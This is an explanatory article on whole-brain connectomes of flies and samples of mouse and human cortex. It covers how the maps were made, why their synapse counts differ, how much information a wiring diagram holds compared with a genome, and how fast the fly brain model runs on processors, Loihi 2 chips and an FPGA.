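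All this has made mapping far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But mistakes can still affect a whole dataset. Members of the FlyWire consortium noticed that the cells around one lopsided structure in the fly's brain seemed to be on the wrong side. The microscope images turned out to be mirror images of the real brain.

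### The complete maps

The worm's map took about a decade. Researchers traced its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). The map combines images from several worms and contains roughly 10,000 synapses. The next big increase in size came in 2023 with a map of a newly hatched fruit fly larva's brain, which has 3,016 neurons and about 500,000 synapses.

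By then researchers had also mapped part of an adult fly's brain. This 2020 map, called the "hemibrain", contained about 20,000 largely complete neurons and took 50 person-years to proofread, more than FlyWire later needed for a whole brain. It left out most of the visual system and most of the region that handles taste and sends commands to the body.

FlyWire's 2024 map of a fly brain has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. More than half of the neurons lie entirely within the parts of the brain that process signals from the eyes. Dorkenwald and colleagues call the map a connectome, but accept that someone could reasonably reserve the word for a map that also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

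Two maps published in 2026 do include it. The first, from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), covers a female fly. A team of 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years on it and accounted for 155,916 neurons, some only roughly corrected. The map lacks the lamina, the first layer of visual processing behind each eye, so its count leaves out about 9,400 neurons.

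The second is the male fly's map, which appeared in *Cell* in September 2026 with 166,700 neurons. As a check that they had missed very few, Berg and colleagues used software to find the nuclei of neurons in the images. Of the 141,780 nuclei it found, 98.9% belonged to a neuron that someone had proofread. (Many sensory neurons have their nuclei outside the brain and nerve cord, so there are fewer nuclei than neurons.)

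| Map | Region | Neurons | Synapses detected | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Whole nervous system | 302 | – | About 10,000 |
| Fly larva, 2023 | Brain | 3,016 | – | About 500,000 |
| FlyWire, adult female, 2024 | Brain | 139,255 | About 130 million | 54.5 million |
| Adult female, 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | Order of 100 million | 18% of those detected |
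| Adult male, 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 312 million | About 125 million |

### Why the synapse counts differ

A fly's synapse usually has one sending site facing several receiving sites, often on different neurons. In the male fly, the software found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites. Both the FlyWire and male fly teams count each pairing of a sender with a receiver as a separate synapse, which gives a larger number than counting sending sites.

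Many of those synapses can't be used in a wiring diagram because nobody knows which neuron one end belongs to. Fly neurons have thick main branches, which are fairly easy to trace, and thin twigs, which often break off in the automatic reconstruction. Most receiving sites are on the twigs, so in FlyWire's map only 45% of receiving sites are attached to a proofread neuron, compared with 94% of sending sites. Both ends are attached for 54.5 million of about 130 million synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the share of attached receiving sites to 50% would mean checking over 700,000 more fragments by hand.

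The male map has 2.4 times as many detected synapses as FlyWire's map, partly because it includes the nerve cord. The nerve cord is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the male map has only 20% more neurons. The two projects also used different microscopes and detection software. Berg and colleagues attribute most of the systematic difference in synapse counts between datasets to technical factors, and they scaled down the male fly's counts before comparing its wiring with the female's.

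Counts of connections vary even more, because researchers often ignore pairs of neurons that share only a few synapses. Some of these weak connections are errors by the detection software. FlyWire's standard analysis counts only connections with at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million. The male map has 25.6 million, apparently with no such minimum. The best threshold can vary within one brain. Another group working with FlyWire's data found that two synapses were enough in the visual areas.

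Even the same map changes as people correct it. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an earlier FlyWire release with 127,978 neurons and 2.61 million connections above the threshold. The later release has 139,255 neurons, which is 9% more, but only 3% more connections, because most of the added neurons were light-sensing cells from the eyes.

Uncertainty about the number of synapses has a fairly small effect on estimates of computing power. Using 130 million synapses instead of 54.5 million multiplies the computation needed to process spikes by 2.4, whereas Carlsmith's range for the FLOP needed per spike at a synapse covers a factor of 100. The missing synapses may be a bigger problem for running the map as a model, since it omits more than half of the synapses detected in the female brain. However, Dorkenwald and colleagues found that nearly all connections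 with more than nine synapses survive, so the losses mainly affect weak connections and make strong ones look weaker than they are.

The fly's synapse count also can't be scaled up by volume to estimate the human count, because the fly's brain has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, while the mammalian cortex has less than one.

### How much brains differ from one another

Fly neurons belong to types, groups of cells that have similar shapes and connect to similar partners, and researchers can recognise the same type in different animals. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), the published version of Berg and colleagues' paper, compares the male map with the female brain and reports that 8,069 types match between the sexes. Another 138 exist in both but have different shapes, 289 exist only in the male and 71 only in the female. So about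 94% of the types are essentially the same in both sexes.

Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly brain are specific to males or have a different shape in females, but 12% have different wiring, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the project. In the female brain, 4% of neurons have different wiring. The 2025 preprint had put the shares with different wiring at 18% in males and 8% in females, which suggests that they depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

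To help tell real differences between the sexes from mistakes in the map, Berg and colleagues compared the left and right sides of each brain. If a connection differs much more between the sexes than between the two sides of one animal, the difference is more likely to be real. The researchers first grouped the neurons by type, which gave 3.74 million connections between types, and then discarded those with too few synapses to be reliable, which left 721,000. Even so, the test flagged 11% of the connections between types that look the same in both sexes. When the researchers reviewed the types that came up most often, most of the apparent differences turned out to come from tracing errors or inconsistent definitions of the types. They left these connections out of their estimate, which is therefore a minimum.

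Brains also vary for reasons other than sex. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared FlyWire's map with the hemibrain, which came from another female. The number of cells of each type and the strong connections were mostly the same in both, but the weak connections were much less consistent. The two sides of one brain differed about as much as the brains of two flies. Both sides have the same genes, so the differences between them must come from chance events during development, from experience or from errors in the map.

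Sometimes a cell is missing. The female brain has one neuron of a type called LoVP109 on each side. The male brain has one only on the left, probably because the right one failed to develop. Researchers mapped the male's right visual area first, and from that side alone the type could have seemed specific to females. Berg and colleagues estimate that such developmental errors affect fewer than 1% of neurons on each side.

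The mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, is more variable. Its main neurons differ considerably between individuals, and some of their inputs are close to random. Schlegel and colleagues found evidence that these neurons compensate by adjusting their total excitatory input, which keeps it in balance with their inhibitory input.

One good map may therefore supply most of the wiring needed to model a typical fly. Copying a particular fly would also require knowing how its wiring differs from that of other flies, and many of those differences are in weak connections, which are the hardest to map accurately.

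### Cubic millimetres of mouse and human cortex

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain at this resolution. The largest mammalian maps each cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex, more than 50 times the volume of a fly's brain.

The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium, which published its main results in 2025, reported more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses in it. That is several times the number of synapses detected in FlyWire's map, but the sample is only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, which has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

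The human sample came from the temporal lobe of a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Researchers at Harvard and Google found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, and the images filled 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). *The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski, 2026) gives some 100 trillion synapses for a whole human brain, so the sample contains about 1.5 millionths of the total.

Software has traced the cells throughout both samples, but people have corrected only a small part of the results. The first public release of the human map, in 2021, included 104 proofread cells. Proofreaders of the mouse map have concentrated on a small minority of its neurons. Many axons also leave the samples, and proofreading cannot show where they go. The maps are therefore useful for measuring synapse density and how nearby cells connect, but nobody can run them as a model of a complete brain.

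### What electron microscopy records and what it misses

A connectome records which neurons connect, the shape of each neuron, and the position of every detected synapse on it. Most simulations ignore shape and synapse position and treat each neuron as a single point, but these details could matter for some cells. In the fly's visual system, a neuron called CT1 receives signals from about 5,000 others and sends signals to about 6,400. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that parts of such large neurons can work somewhat independently, so it might be better to model CT1 as many small units. The connectome provides the anatomy for such a model, but not the electrical properties of each part.

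The most important thing missing from the maps is the strength of each synapse. Modellers commonly estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, assuming that ten synapses have ten times the effect of one. This is only a rough guide. In some fly neurons, an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so current flows through it ten times as easily. Inhibition can also work by making the membrane leakier, which weakens all the other inputs instead of subtracting a fixed amount from them.

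Electron microscopy also reveals little about receptors and ion channels. The same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another if they have different receptors. FlyWire's researchers therefore rely on the general rule that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. Two cells with the same wiring can behave differently. Berg and colleagues give the example of LHPV6q1, a neuron that fires at different rates in males and females even without stimulation, although they found no difference in its wiring.

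Most gap junctions are missing too. The worm's map includes them, but the images of the adult fly aren't detailed enough to identify them reliably. A wiring diagram also doesn't show where neuromodulators go after neurons release them, or which cells respond. The team that mapped the female brain and cord plans to add information about neuropeptides, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. Glia appear in the images. They and other non-neuronal cells account for about 13% of the cell bodies in FlyWire's data, but proofreaders have corrected only a few of these cells.

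Some of these gaps come from the imaging method, and a different method may fill them. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the preserved tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can then label particular proteins, including some that help determine how a synapse works. Zanichelli and colleagues think the technique could also become cheaper than electron microscopy for large brains.

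However, images of dead tissue can't show activity. FlyWire's fly died at seven days old and the male at five, and their maps show neither how the neurons were firing nor how the synapses would have changed with further experience. To find that out, researchers have to record from living animals, and they rarely have both a recording and a map from the same individual. The mouse sample is one exception, and Google's researchers have released a preliminary dataset with both for a larval zebrafish, whose transparent body let them record activity across the brain before mapping it.

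## How many bits a wiring diagram holds

The microscope images of the fly brain that FlyWire mapped fill more than 100 terabytes, but the wiring diagram that researchers extracted from them would fit in about 30 megabytes. People use figures like this to argue about how much of its wiring an animal can inherit, since a genome also holds a limited amount of information. Others treat synapses as equivalent to the parameters of an AI model (the numbers it adjusts during training) and conclude that a machine needs about as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

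Both arguments measure information in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte. Since n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities, naming one item out of N takes log2 N bits.

### The count for FlyWire

Schlegel and colleagues represent the FlyWire map as 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections, including those with only one synapse. The simplest way to store the map is to list, for each neuron, the neurons it sends signals to. Naming one neuron out of 139,255 takes 17.1 bits, so the lists come to:

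15.1 million × 17.1 bits = 258 million bits ≈ 32 megabytes

Marking where each neuron's list begins adds less than 1%.

These lists waste some space, because the order of the names in them doesn't matter. The average neuron has 108 targets. If a programmer sorts them by number, it is enough to store the gap between each target and the next. The gaps average about 1,280, and smaller numbers take fewer bits. To find the minimum, one can count all the possible networks with N neurons and M connections. There are N² ordered pairs of neurons, and the number of bits needed to say which M of them are connected is approximately:

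M · log2(eN²/M) = 15.1 million × 11.8 bits = 178 million bits ≈ 22 megabytes

Here e is about 2.718. If every network of this size were equally likely, no method of storage could do better on average.

Storing the strength of each connection, measured in synapses, takes a little more space. The average connection has 3.6 synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues found 27 with more than 1,000 and one with more than 2,400. Twelve bits per connection would cover the strongest, but a code that uses shorter symbols for small numbers takes less space because small numbers are much more common. Whole numbers from 1 upwards with an average of 3.6 need at most about 3.1 bits each on average, so the strengths add no more than 6 megabytes. Recording which of six neurotransmitters each neuron uses adds 45 kilobytes, bringing the total to about 28 megabytes.

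This figure can change several-fold depending on what is included. Storing only the 2.7 million connections with at least five synapses, without their strengths, takes about 5 megabytes. But FlyWire was able to assign fewer than half of the synapses it detected to a pair of neurons. If including the rest increased the number of connections in proportion, the 22 megabytes would become about 47.

The diagram also leaves out where each synapse is. Recording a synapse's position to within 10 nanometres in the synapse-bearing part of the fly's brain takes about 44 bits, or about 300 megabytes for all 54.5 million synapses. That is ten times the size of the wiring diagram but a tiny fraction of the size of the images. The images also record the shape and contents of every cell, and a lot of noise.

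### Patterns that shorten the description

A real brain's wiring is not random, so a shorter description should be possible. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, measured how much shorter for several small brains and parts of brains. They started with the random-network code and then tried codes that use three kinds of pattern: some neurons have far more connections than others, many pairs of neurons connect in both directions, and certain arrangements of three to five neurons recur. Each code had to include a description of the patterns it used, so adding a spurious pattern would make it longer. When the researchers tested the method on artificial random networks, it found no spurious recurring arrangements.

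The table compares the bits they saved with the length of the random-network code, calculated from their counts of neurons and connections.

| Network | Connections | Random-network code (bits) | Bits saved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, nervous system | 2,955 | 19,000 | 2,167 | 11% |
| Fly larva, whole brain | 110,140 | 852,000 | 149,521 | 18% |
| Adult fly, right lateral horn | 100,914 | 799,000 | 109,473 | 14% |
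| Adult fly, right mushroom body | 247,863 | 1,932,000 | 429,773 | 22% |
| Adult fly, right antennal lobe | 36,901 | 198,000 | 76,007 | 38% |

The last three networks are parts of the brain that process smells. Savings of 14% to 38% would reduce FlyWire's 22 megabytes to between 14 and 19, although nobody has applied this method to the whole adult brain. Most of the savings came from the first two kinds of pattern. The recurring arrangements accounted for about a fifth of the saving in the larva and only 3% in the adult mushroom body.

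Bénichou and colleagues didn't use cell types, which could shorten the description of the visual system much further. The fly's eye has about 800 facets, and the circuit behind each one is much the same. The light-sensing cells of each facet connect to a cell of type L1, which connects to one of type Mi1. Listing the roughly 800 connections from L1 to Mi1 takes about 13,700 bits at 17.1 bits each, but the list can be replaced with a single rule that each L1 connects to the Mi1 behind the same facet.

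*Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 38,500 neurons that lie within the fly's right optic lobe, the visual region behind the right eye, into 227 types. A table of every possible connection between the neurons would have about 1.5 billion entries, while a table of connections between types has about 52,000. The smaller table leaves out which individual cells connect, such as which cell of type L1 connects to which cell of type Mi1. Recovering the full map would also require the rules for matching cells by position and a list of every exception, so the wiring compresses less than the 29,000-fold difference in table size suggests.

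The rest of the brain is less repetitive. In the central brain, Schlegel and colleagues found that 59% of the types they could match between flies had just one neuron on each side. For these types, the main repetition is between left and right. About 60% of the connections between types on one side also appear on the other, so describing the second side as a list of differences from the first would take roughly half as many bits as describing it from scratch. This would save about a quarter of the bits overall.

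The larva's brain isn't perfectly symmetrical either. Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*, compared 1,506 neurons on each side and found that the left side had 93% as many connections as the right. They couldn't tell whether the difference was biological or came from the mapping. After they adjusted for it, two groups of connections from the main neurons of the mushroom body still differed between the two sides.

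Different flies also share much of their wiring. FlyWire's brain has 53% of the connections between cell types found in the hemibrain. Connections with more than ten synapses recur over 90% of the time, and they contain 79% of the synapses despite being only 16% of all connections. A shared template could therefore describe most of the strong wiring, with a list of each fly's differences from it.

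Some of those differences are mapping errors. Schlegel and colleagues simulated tracing and detection errors and found that, on average, such errors could explain 65% of the variation in connection strength between the two sides. An exact description of the map has to include every error, so errors take up part of the 28 megabytes.

### How much of the wiring a task needs

The number of bits in a wiring diagram does not measure what the network can do. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared a simple model with the fly's measured visual wiring to models with shuffled wiring. Shuffling removes patterns, so a shuffled network should take at least as many bits to describe. When the shuffling preserved the total length of wiring and the mix of long and short connections, the model was always slightly less accurate than with the real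 wiring. Networks with many extra long-range connections were more accurate than the fly's but used more wiring. For this task, much of the exact wiring pattern seems to make little difference.

A single behaviour may also need only a small part of the diagram. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated circuit of 148 neurons that other researchers had extracted from a larger model of how flies walk. A complete table of which neurons connect to which would take 21,904 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. The circuit worked in all 32 final test runs, each with different settings for the neurons. Removing any one of its three interneurons, which connect its inputs to its outputs, stopped it from working.

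Different tasks require different neurons. For two tasks, the smallest working circuits the researchers found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons that every circuit had to keep, they shared only 3 of 11 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that these results apply to a simulator and don't show that a living fly could do without the other neurons. The 148-neuron circuit also reportedly keeps the rhythm of walking but can no longer adjust its speed to the strength of the stimulus.

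### How much one synapse can store

Synapses differ in strength as well as in which neurons they join. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. In mammals, a bigger dendritic spine generally has a stronger synapse. The researchers looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same incoming spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell, so their spines should be the same size if experience sets synaptic strength precisely.

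A block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres contained 287 complete spines. In ten pairs, the same axon contacted two spines on the same dendrite, and two other animals provided seven more pairs. The two spines in a pair were nearly identical, and their head volumes typically varied by 8.3%. When one axon contacted spines on two different dendrites, the variation was 39%, no different from that of randomly chosen spines.

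The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. With a variation of 8.3%, about 26 distinct sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Distinguishing 26 possibilities takes log2 26 = 4.7 bits. At a stricter standard of 76%, 23 sizes fit, which takes 4.5 bits.

This precision is surprising because synapses are unreliable. A synapse that releases neurotransmitter for only one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size this precisely, which would take about 22 minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues conclude that synapses somehow average their activity over minutes.

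There are several reasons to treat the 4.7-bit estimate with caution. The researchers sampled 17 pairs, excluded a group of three synapses on one dendrite that matched less well, and inferred strength from size. Above all, a synapse holds log2 26 bits only if all 26 sizes are equally common, and small spines are far more common than large ones. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* accounts for the distribution of sizes and estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, depending on the group of spines, which is equivalent to 4 to 10 states. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits, compared with earlier estimates of 2.7 to 4.7, and attributes the difference to the method of calculation.

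At 1.9 to 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses, which is at the low end of estimates for the human brain, would hold 24 to 59 terabytes. An outside observer could read that much from the sizes of the synapses, but the brain may be able to use much less. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, without direct access to each synapse. It also notes that a synapse can store information through which partner it connects to. A connection to one of 1,000 possible partners, for example, would store about 10 bits, about twice as many as a synapse with 26 possible strengths.

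Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied model synapses with a limited number of strengths, in which new memories overwrite old ones. Below a threshold number of synapses per neuron, which was comparable to the number in real neurons, these synapses stored about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuously varying strengths. More distinguishable strengths may therefore add little usable memory.

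### Wiring diagrams and genomes

DNA has four different bases, so each base pair holds two bits. The fly's genome has somewhere around 140 to 180 million base pairs, or 35 to 45 megabytes, which is similar to the size of its wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 0.8 gigabytes. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of 10^14 human synapses would need:

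10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits ≈ 450 terabytes

| Animal | Wiring list | Genome | Wiring ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2.4 kilobytes | 25 megabytes | 1/10,000 |
| Fly | 22 megabytes | 35 to 45 megabytes | About 1/2 |
| Human | 450 terabytes | 0.8 gigabytes | About 600,000 |

The worm and fly figures use the random-network minimum, which for the human brain would be about 345 terabytes if every synapse joined a different pair of neurons. Published human estimates are higher because they use less compact formats. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) gives 390 to 600 terabytes for 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and ten times as much for 10,000 synapses each. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives 1.3 × 10^16 bits, or about 1,600 terabytes, which by its estimate is about a million times what DNA can hold.

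The neuroscientist Anthony Zador based an argument on this gap in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, such as a foal walking within hours, so much of their ability must be inherited. But the genome of a large-brained animal is far too small to list its brain's connections. Zador concludes that the genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain whose wiring already works reasonably well. He calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favours simple rules that work in many situations over rules that fit only a few. The rule connecting L1 to Mi1 is of this kind, since it covers 800 connections and would cover 8,000 in a larger eye.

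The argument shows that the human genome can't contain an arbitrary list of connections, but not how much of the wiring comes from rules. The 450 terabytes is the size of the list before anyone looks for patterns. If simple rules produced the whole brain, a few hundred megabytes might be enough to describe it. Wiring that doesn't follow from inherited rules must come from chance or experience.

Chance can produce a lot of information from a short rule. Suppose 2,000 neurons each pick six inputs at random from 130 candidates, roughly as the mushroom body's main neurons seem to do. The rule fits in one sentence, but recording the result takes about 8 kilobytes. The result differs in every animal, and a perfect copy of a brain would have to include it, even if another random choice would have worked just as well.

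The fly's genome doesn't specify every connection in its brain, even though it is large enough to hold that much information. The two sides of the brain share the same genes, but their wiring differs by more than mapping errors can explain. The genome also has to hold the instructions for the rest of the fly's body.

Nobody knows how much of human wiring is learned. To fill 450 terabytes through learning alone by the age of 30, a person would have to store almost 4 million bits every second. That seems far more than people retain, which suggests that much of the exact pattern comes from chance, from rules nobody has worked out, or from both. A single map isn't enough to answer the question. In *Reply to Castro et al*, Chapochnikov, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2023) dispute a claim that a connectome alone had been used to test for learning in one of the fly larva's smell circuits. In their own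 model, either genes or activity could set the strengths of the synapses.

The wiring also keeps changing. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover of up to 15% of spines per day in rodents' sensory cortex and 5% in their motor cortex. Carlsmith used a far lower rate of 3% to 5% over two weeks. At the higher rates, a list of a brain's synapses would soon be out of date, although the strongest connections may last much longer.

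The genome may be a better guide than the wiring diagram to how much information designers must supply for a machine that only has to match human abilities. In principle, less than a gigabyte of inherited rules is enough to produce a brain that can learn everything people learn, given a human body and upbringing. Copying a particular person would also require the information added by chance and experience.

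### Why bits do not determine FLOP/s

The size of a wiring diagram doesn't determine the computing power needed to run it. Two programs can store the same diagram of a fly's brain but do very different amounts of work. If neurons fire once per second on average, a program that updates every connection every 0.1 milliseconds does 10,000 times as many updates as one that updates a connection only when its input neuron fires.

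Compressing the map doesn't necessarily reduce the arithmetic needed for a simulation either. One rule can describe the connections behind all 800 facets of the fly's eye, but each facet receives light from a different part of the scene, so the simulation still has to calculate the activity of all 800 L1 cells.

A small amount of data can also require a lot of computing. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran the male fly's map on a single chip. The current state of all 166,700 neurons took up less than a megabyte, but the program had to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. Keeping that data in memory outside the chip would have required moving about 17 gigabytes per second.

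### Are synapses like AI parameters?

In an artificial neural network, most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. A synapse does a similar job, so people often compare the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses with the number of parameters in an AI model. A parameter and a synapse also seem to hold a similar number of bits. Engineers usually store a parameter in 16 bits and can often cut this to 8 or 4 without losing much performance, while estimates for a synapse range from 1.9 to 4.7 bits.

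But several synapses between the same two neurons can act as one weight, so a synapse is often the wrong unit to count. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) merged the fly's roughly 50 million synapses into 15 million weights, most of them between −100 and 100. They note that many artificial networks in practical use are larger than the fly's brain. Those networks do different jobs, though, so their size doesn't show that they are more capable than a fly.

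The number of independent weights may be smaller still. Many image-recognition networks apply the same few parameters at every position in an image. A fly can't share a synapse between positions, so it grows a separate copy of the circuit behind each facet of its eye. Counting the copies as separate parameters overstates how much the visual system had to learn or inherit.

Counting only strengths has the opposite problem, because it ignores the information about which neurons are connected. In a typical layer of an artificial network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so a weight's position in the table identifies the two units it joins. The fly's brain has only about one in 1,300 of its possible connections. Specifying which ones exist takes 11.8 bits per connection, compared with at most 3.1 for the number of synapses. The total is about 15 bits, close to the 16 bits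 of an ordinary parameter, but most of them specify which neurons the connection joins rather than its strength.

Synapses and parameters also require different amounts of computation per second. When a language model generates text, it typically uses each active parameter once per token (a word or part of a word), which takes about two FLOP. A model that used 10^12 parameters for every token and produced 50 tokens per second would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. A simulated brain with 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike per second and using one FLOP per spike, would need the same amount for its synapses, even though it has 100 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

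## The hardware needed to run the fly's wiring diagram

Researchers can now run a fly-sized brain model and time it instead of estimating the computing power it would need. They have run one on an ordinary processor, a group of experimental Intel chips and, in October 2026, a single low-cost chip. These runs use nearly the same equations, so their speeds differ mainly because of the hardware, the software and how often the simulated neurons fire.

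### The model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the original model from a FlyWire release with 127,400 neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). It is a leaky integrate-and-fire model in which each neuron has two changing quantities, its voltage v and the input g it is receiving from other neurons.

20 ms · dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + g

5 ms · dg/dt = −g

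When a spike arrives, g jumps by the weight of the connection and then fades, halving about every 3.5 milliseconds. The voltage moves more slowly towards v_rest + g. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45. Its voltage then returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches all its targets 1.8 milliseconds after the neuron fires. Every neuron has the same constants, which the researchers took from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. In the model, a light-sensing cell and a motor neuron therefore differ only in their connections.

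The weight of each connection comes from the map:

w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign of a connection depends on the neurotransmitter that software predicted from the microscope images. The model makes all of a neuron's connections inhibitory if more than half of its sending sites appear to use GABA or glutamate, and excitatory otherwise. About 7% of the neurons appear to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act as slow neuromodulators, but the model treats these neurons as ordinary excitatory ones.

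The researchers fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second would cause a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

With these numbers, a spike through an excitatory connection of ten synapses raises g by 2.75 millivolts. The input fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about 0.43 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, which would take simultaneous spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses. The average connection in FlyWire's map has fewer than four synapses.

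The weights stay fixed throughout a run, so the model cannot learn. It also leaves out neuron shapes, gap junctions, neuropeptides, differences between receptors and the fact that some fly neurons don't spike. No neuron fires unless the researchers stimulate it or another neuron excites it. Most of the brain therefore stays silent in most experiments, so the model needs less computation than one with constant background activity.

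### Speed on a processor and on Loihi 2

Shiu and colleagues reported that one second of simulated activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread, 300 times slower than real time. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran a slightly larger version in the same program, Brian 2, and needed 4.4 seconds per simulated second. The model had barely changed, so most of the 70-fold difference probably comes from the computer and how the researchers set up the program.

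The Sandia team then moved the model to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, with a design based partly on nervous systems. Each chip has 120 usable cores, each with its own small memory, and the cores send one another spikes.

For their main test, the researchers stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons at 150 spikes per second. Only about 0.3% of the brain's neurons fired, and neurons across the whole brain averaged about 0.1 spikes per second. To test the hardware under heavier activity, they also made every neuron fire at random at a chosen rate, with synapses too weak to affect anything. Those runs measure how the hardware handles spike traffic, not how a fly's brain behaves.

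The table gives the seconds needed for each simulated second. STACS is another simulator, which Wang and colleagues ran as eight parallel processes.

| Hardware or software | Sugar test | 0.5 spikes/s | 5 spikes/s | 40 spikes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| STACS | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 0.1 ms steps | 0.054 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 5.8 |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips, 1 ms steps | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 4.8 |

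With 0.1-millisecond steps, the Loihi chips ran the sugar test almost 19 times faster than real time. They only just kept up with real time at 5 spikes per second, and at 40 they ran nearly six times slower than real time. Brian 2 took only 38% longer at 40 spikes per second than at 0.5, which suggests that it spends most of its time on work it repeats at every step, whether or not any neurons fire. The Loihi chips' speed advantage over Brian 2 therefore fell from 82-fold in the sugar test to 2.4-fold in the busiest run.

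The researchers also checked that the chips were running the same model. The stimulated neurons receive their input at random times, so the spikes differ between runs even in Brian 2. The team therefore compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs. Most rates agreed closely with Brian 2's, and the researchers traced the remaining differences to two shortcuts they had taken on the chips. One shortcut capped the strongest weights, 1,091 of the 15 million. When the researchers added both shortcuts to the STACS version, it reproduced the chips' firing rates.

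### The whole nervous system on one chip

Ye's project at the University of Tokyo uses much more modest hardware. It runs the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The simulation uses the same kind of neuron and the same time constants as Shiu's model.

Ye timed the chip while showing the simulated fly images of handwritten digits. The chip took an average of 86.83 milliseconds to simulate each 100-millisecond window, or 0.87 of real time. The slowest of 2,000 windows took 93.05 milliseconds. In a more detailed simulation of the chip's circuits, about 8% of the individual 0.1-millisecond steps ran over their allotted time, but steps with less activity made up the lost time.

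Brighter images could push the chip past its 100-millisecond limit. Five of 28 artificial test patterns exceeded it at least some of the time, and a completely white image took 108 milliseconds on average. The chip has seven processing units, each of which takes four or five clock ticks to add one incoming spike to its target. At 80 million ticks per second, the seven units can deliver at most 140 million spikes per second, even if they spend no time updating neurons. That is about five spikes per second for each of the map's 25.6 million connections.

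Both projects' real-time results therefore depend on a fairly quiet brain, and the map alone doesn't show how active a real fly's brain is.

### Why memory was the obstacle

These models need little arithmetic. On the Tokyo chip, each neuron needs three multiplications per update, so 166,700 neurons updated 10,000 times per second need 5 × 10^9 multiplications per simulated second. A high-end gaming card can do about 16,000 times as many operations per second. Both projects spent most of their effort on fitting data into small memories.

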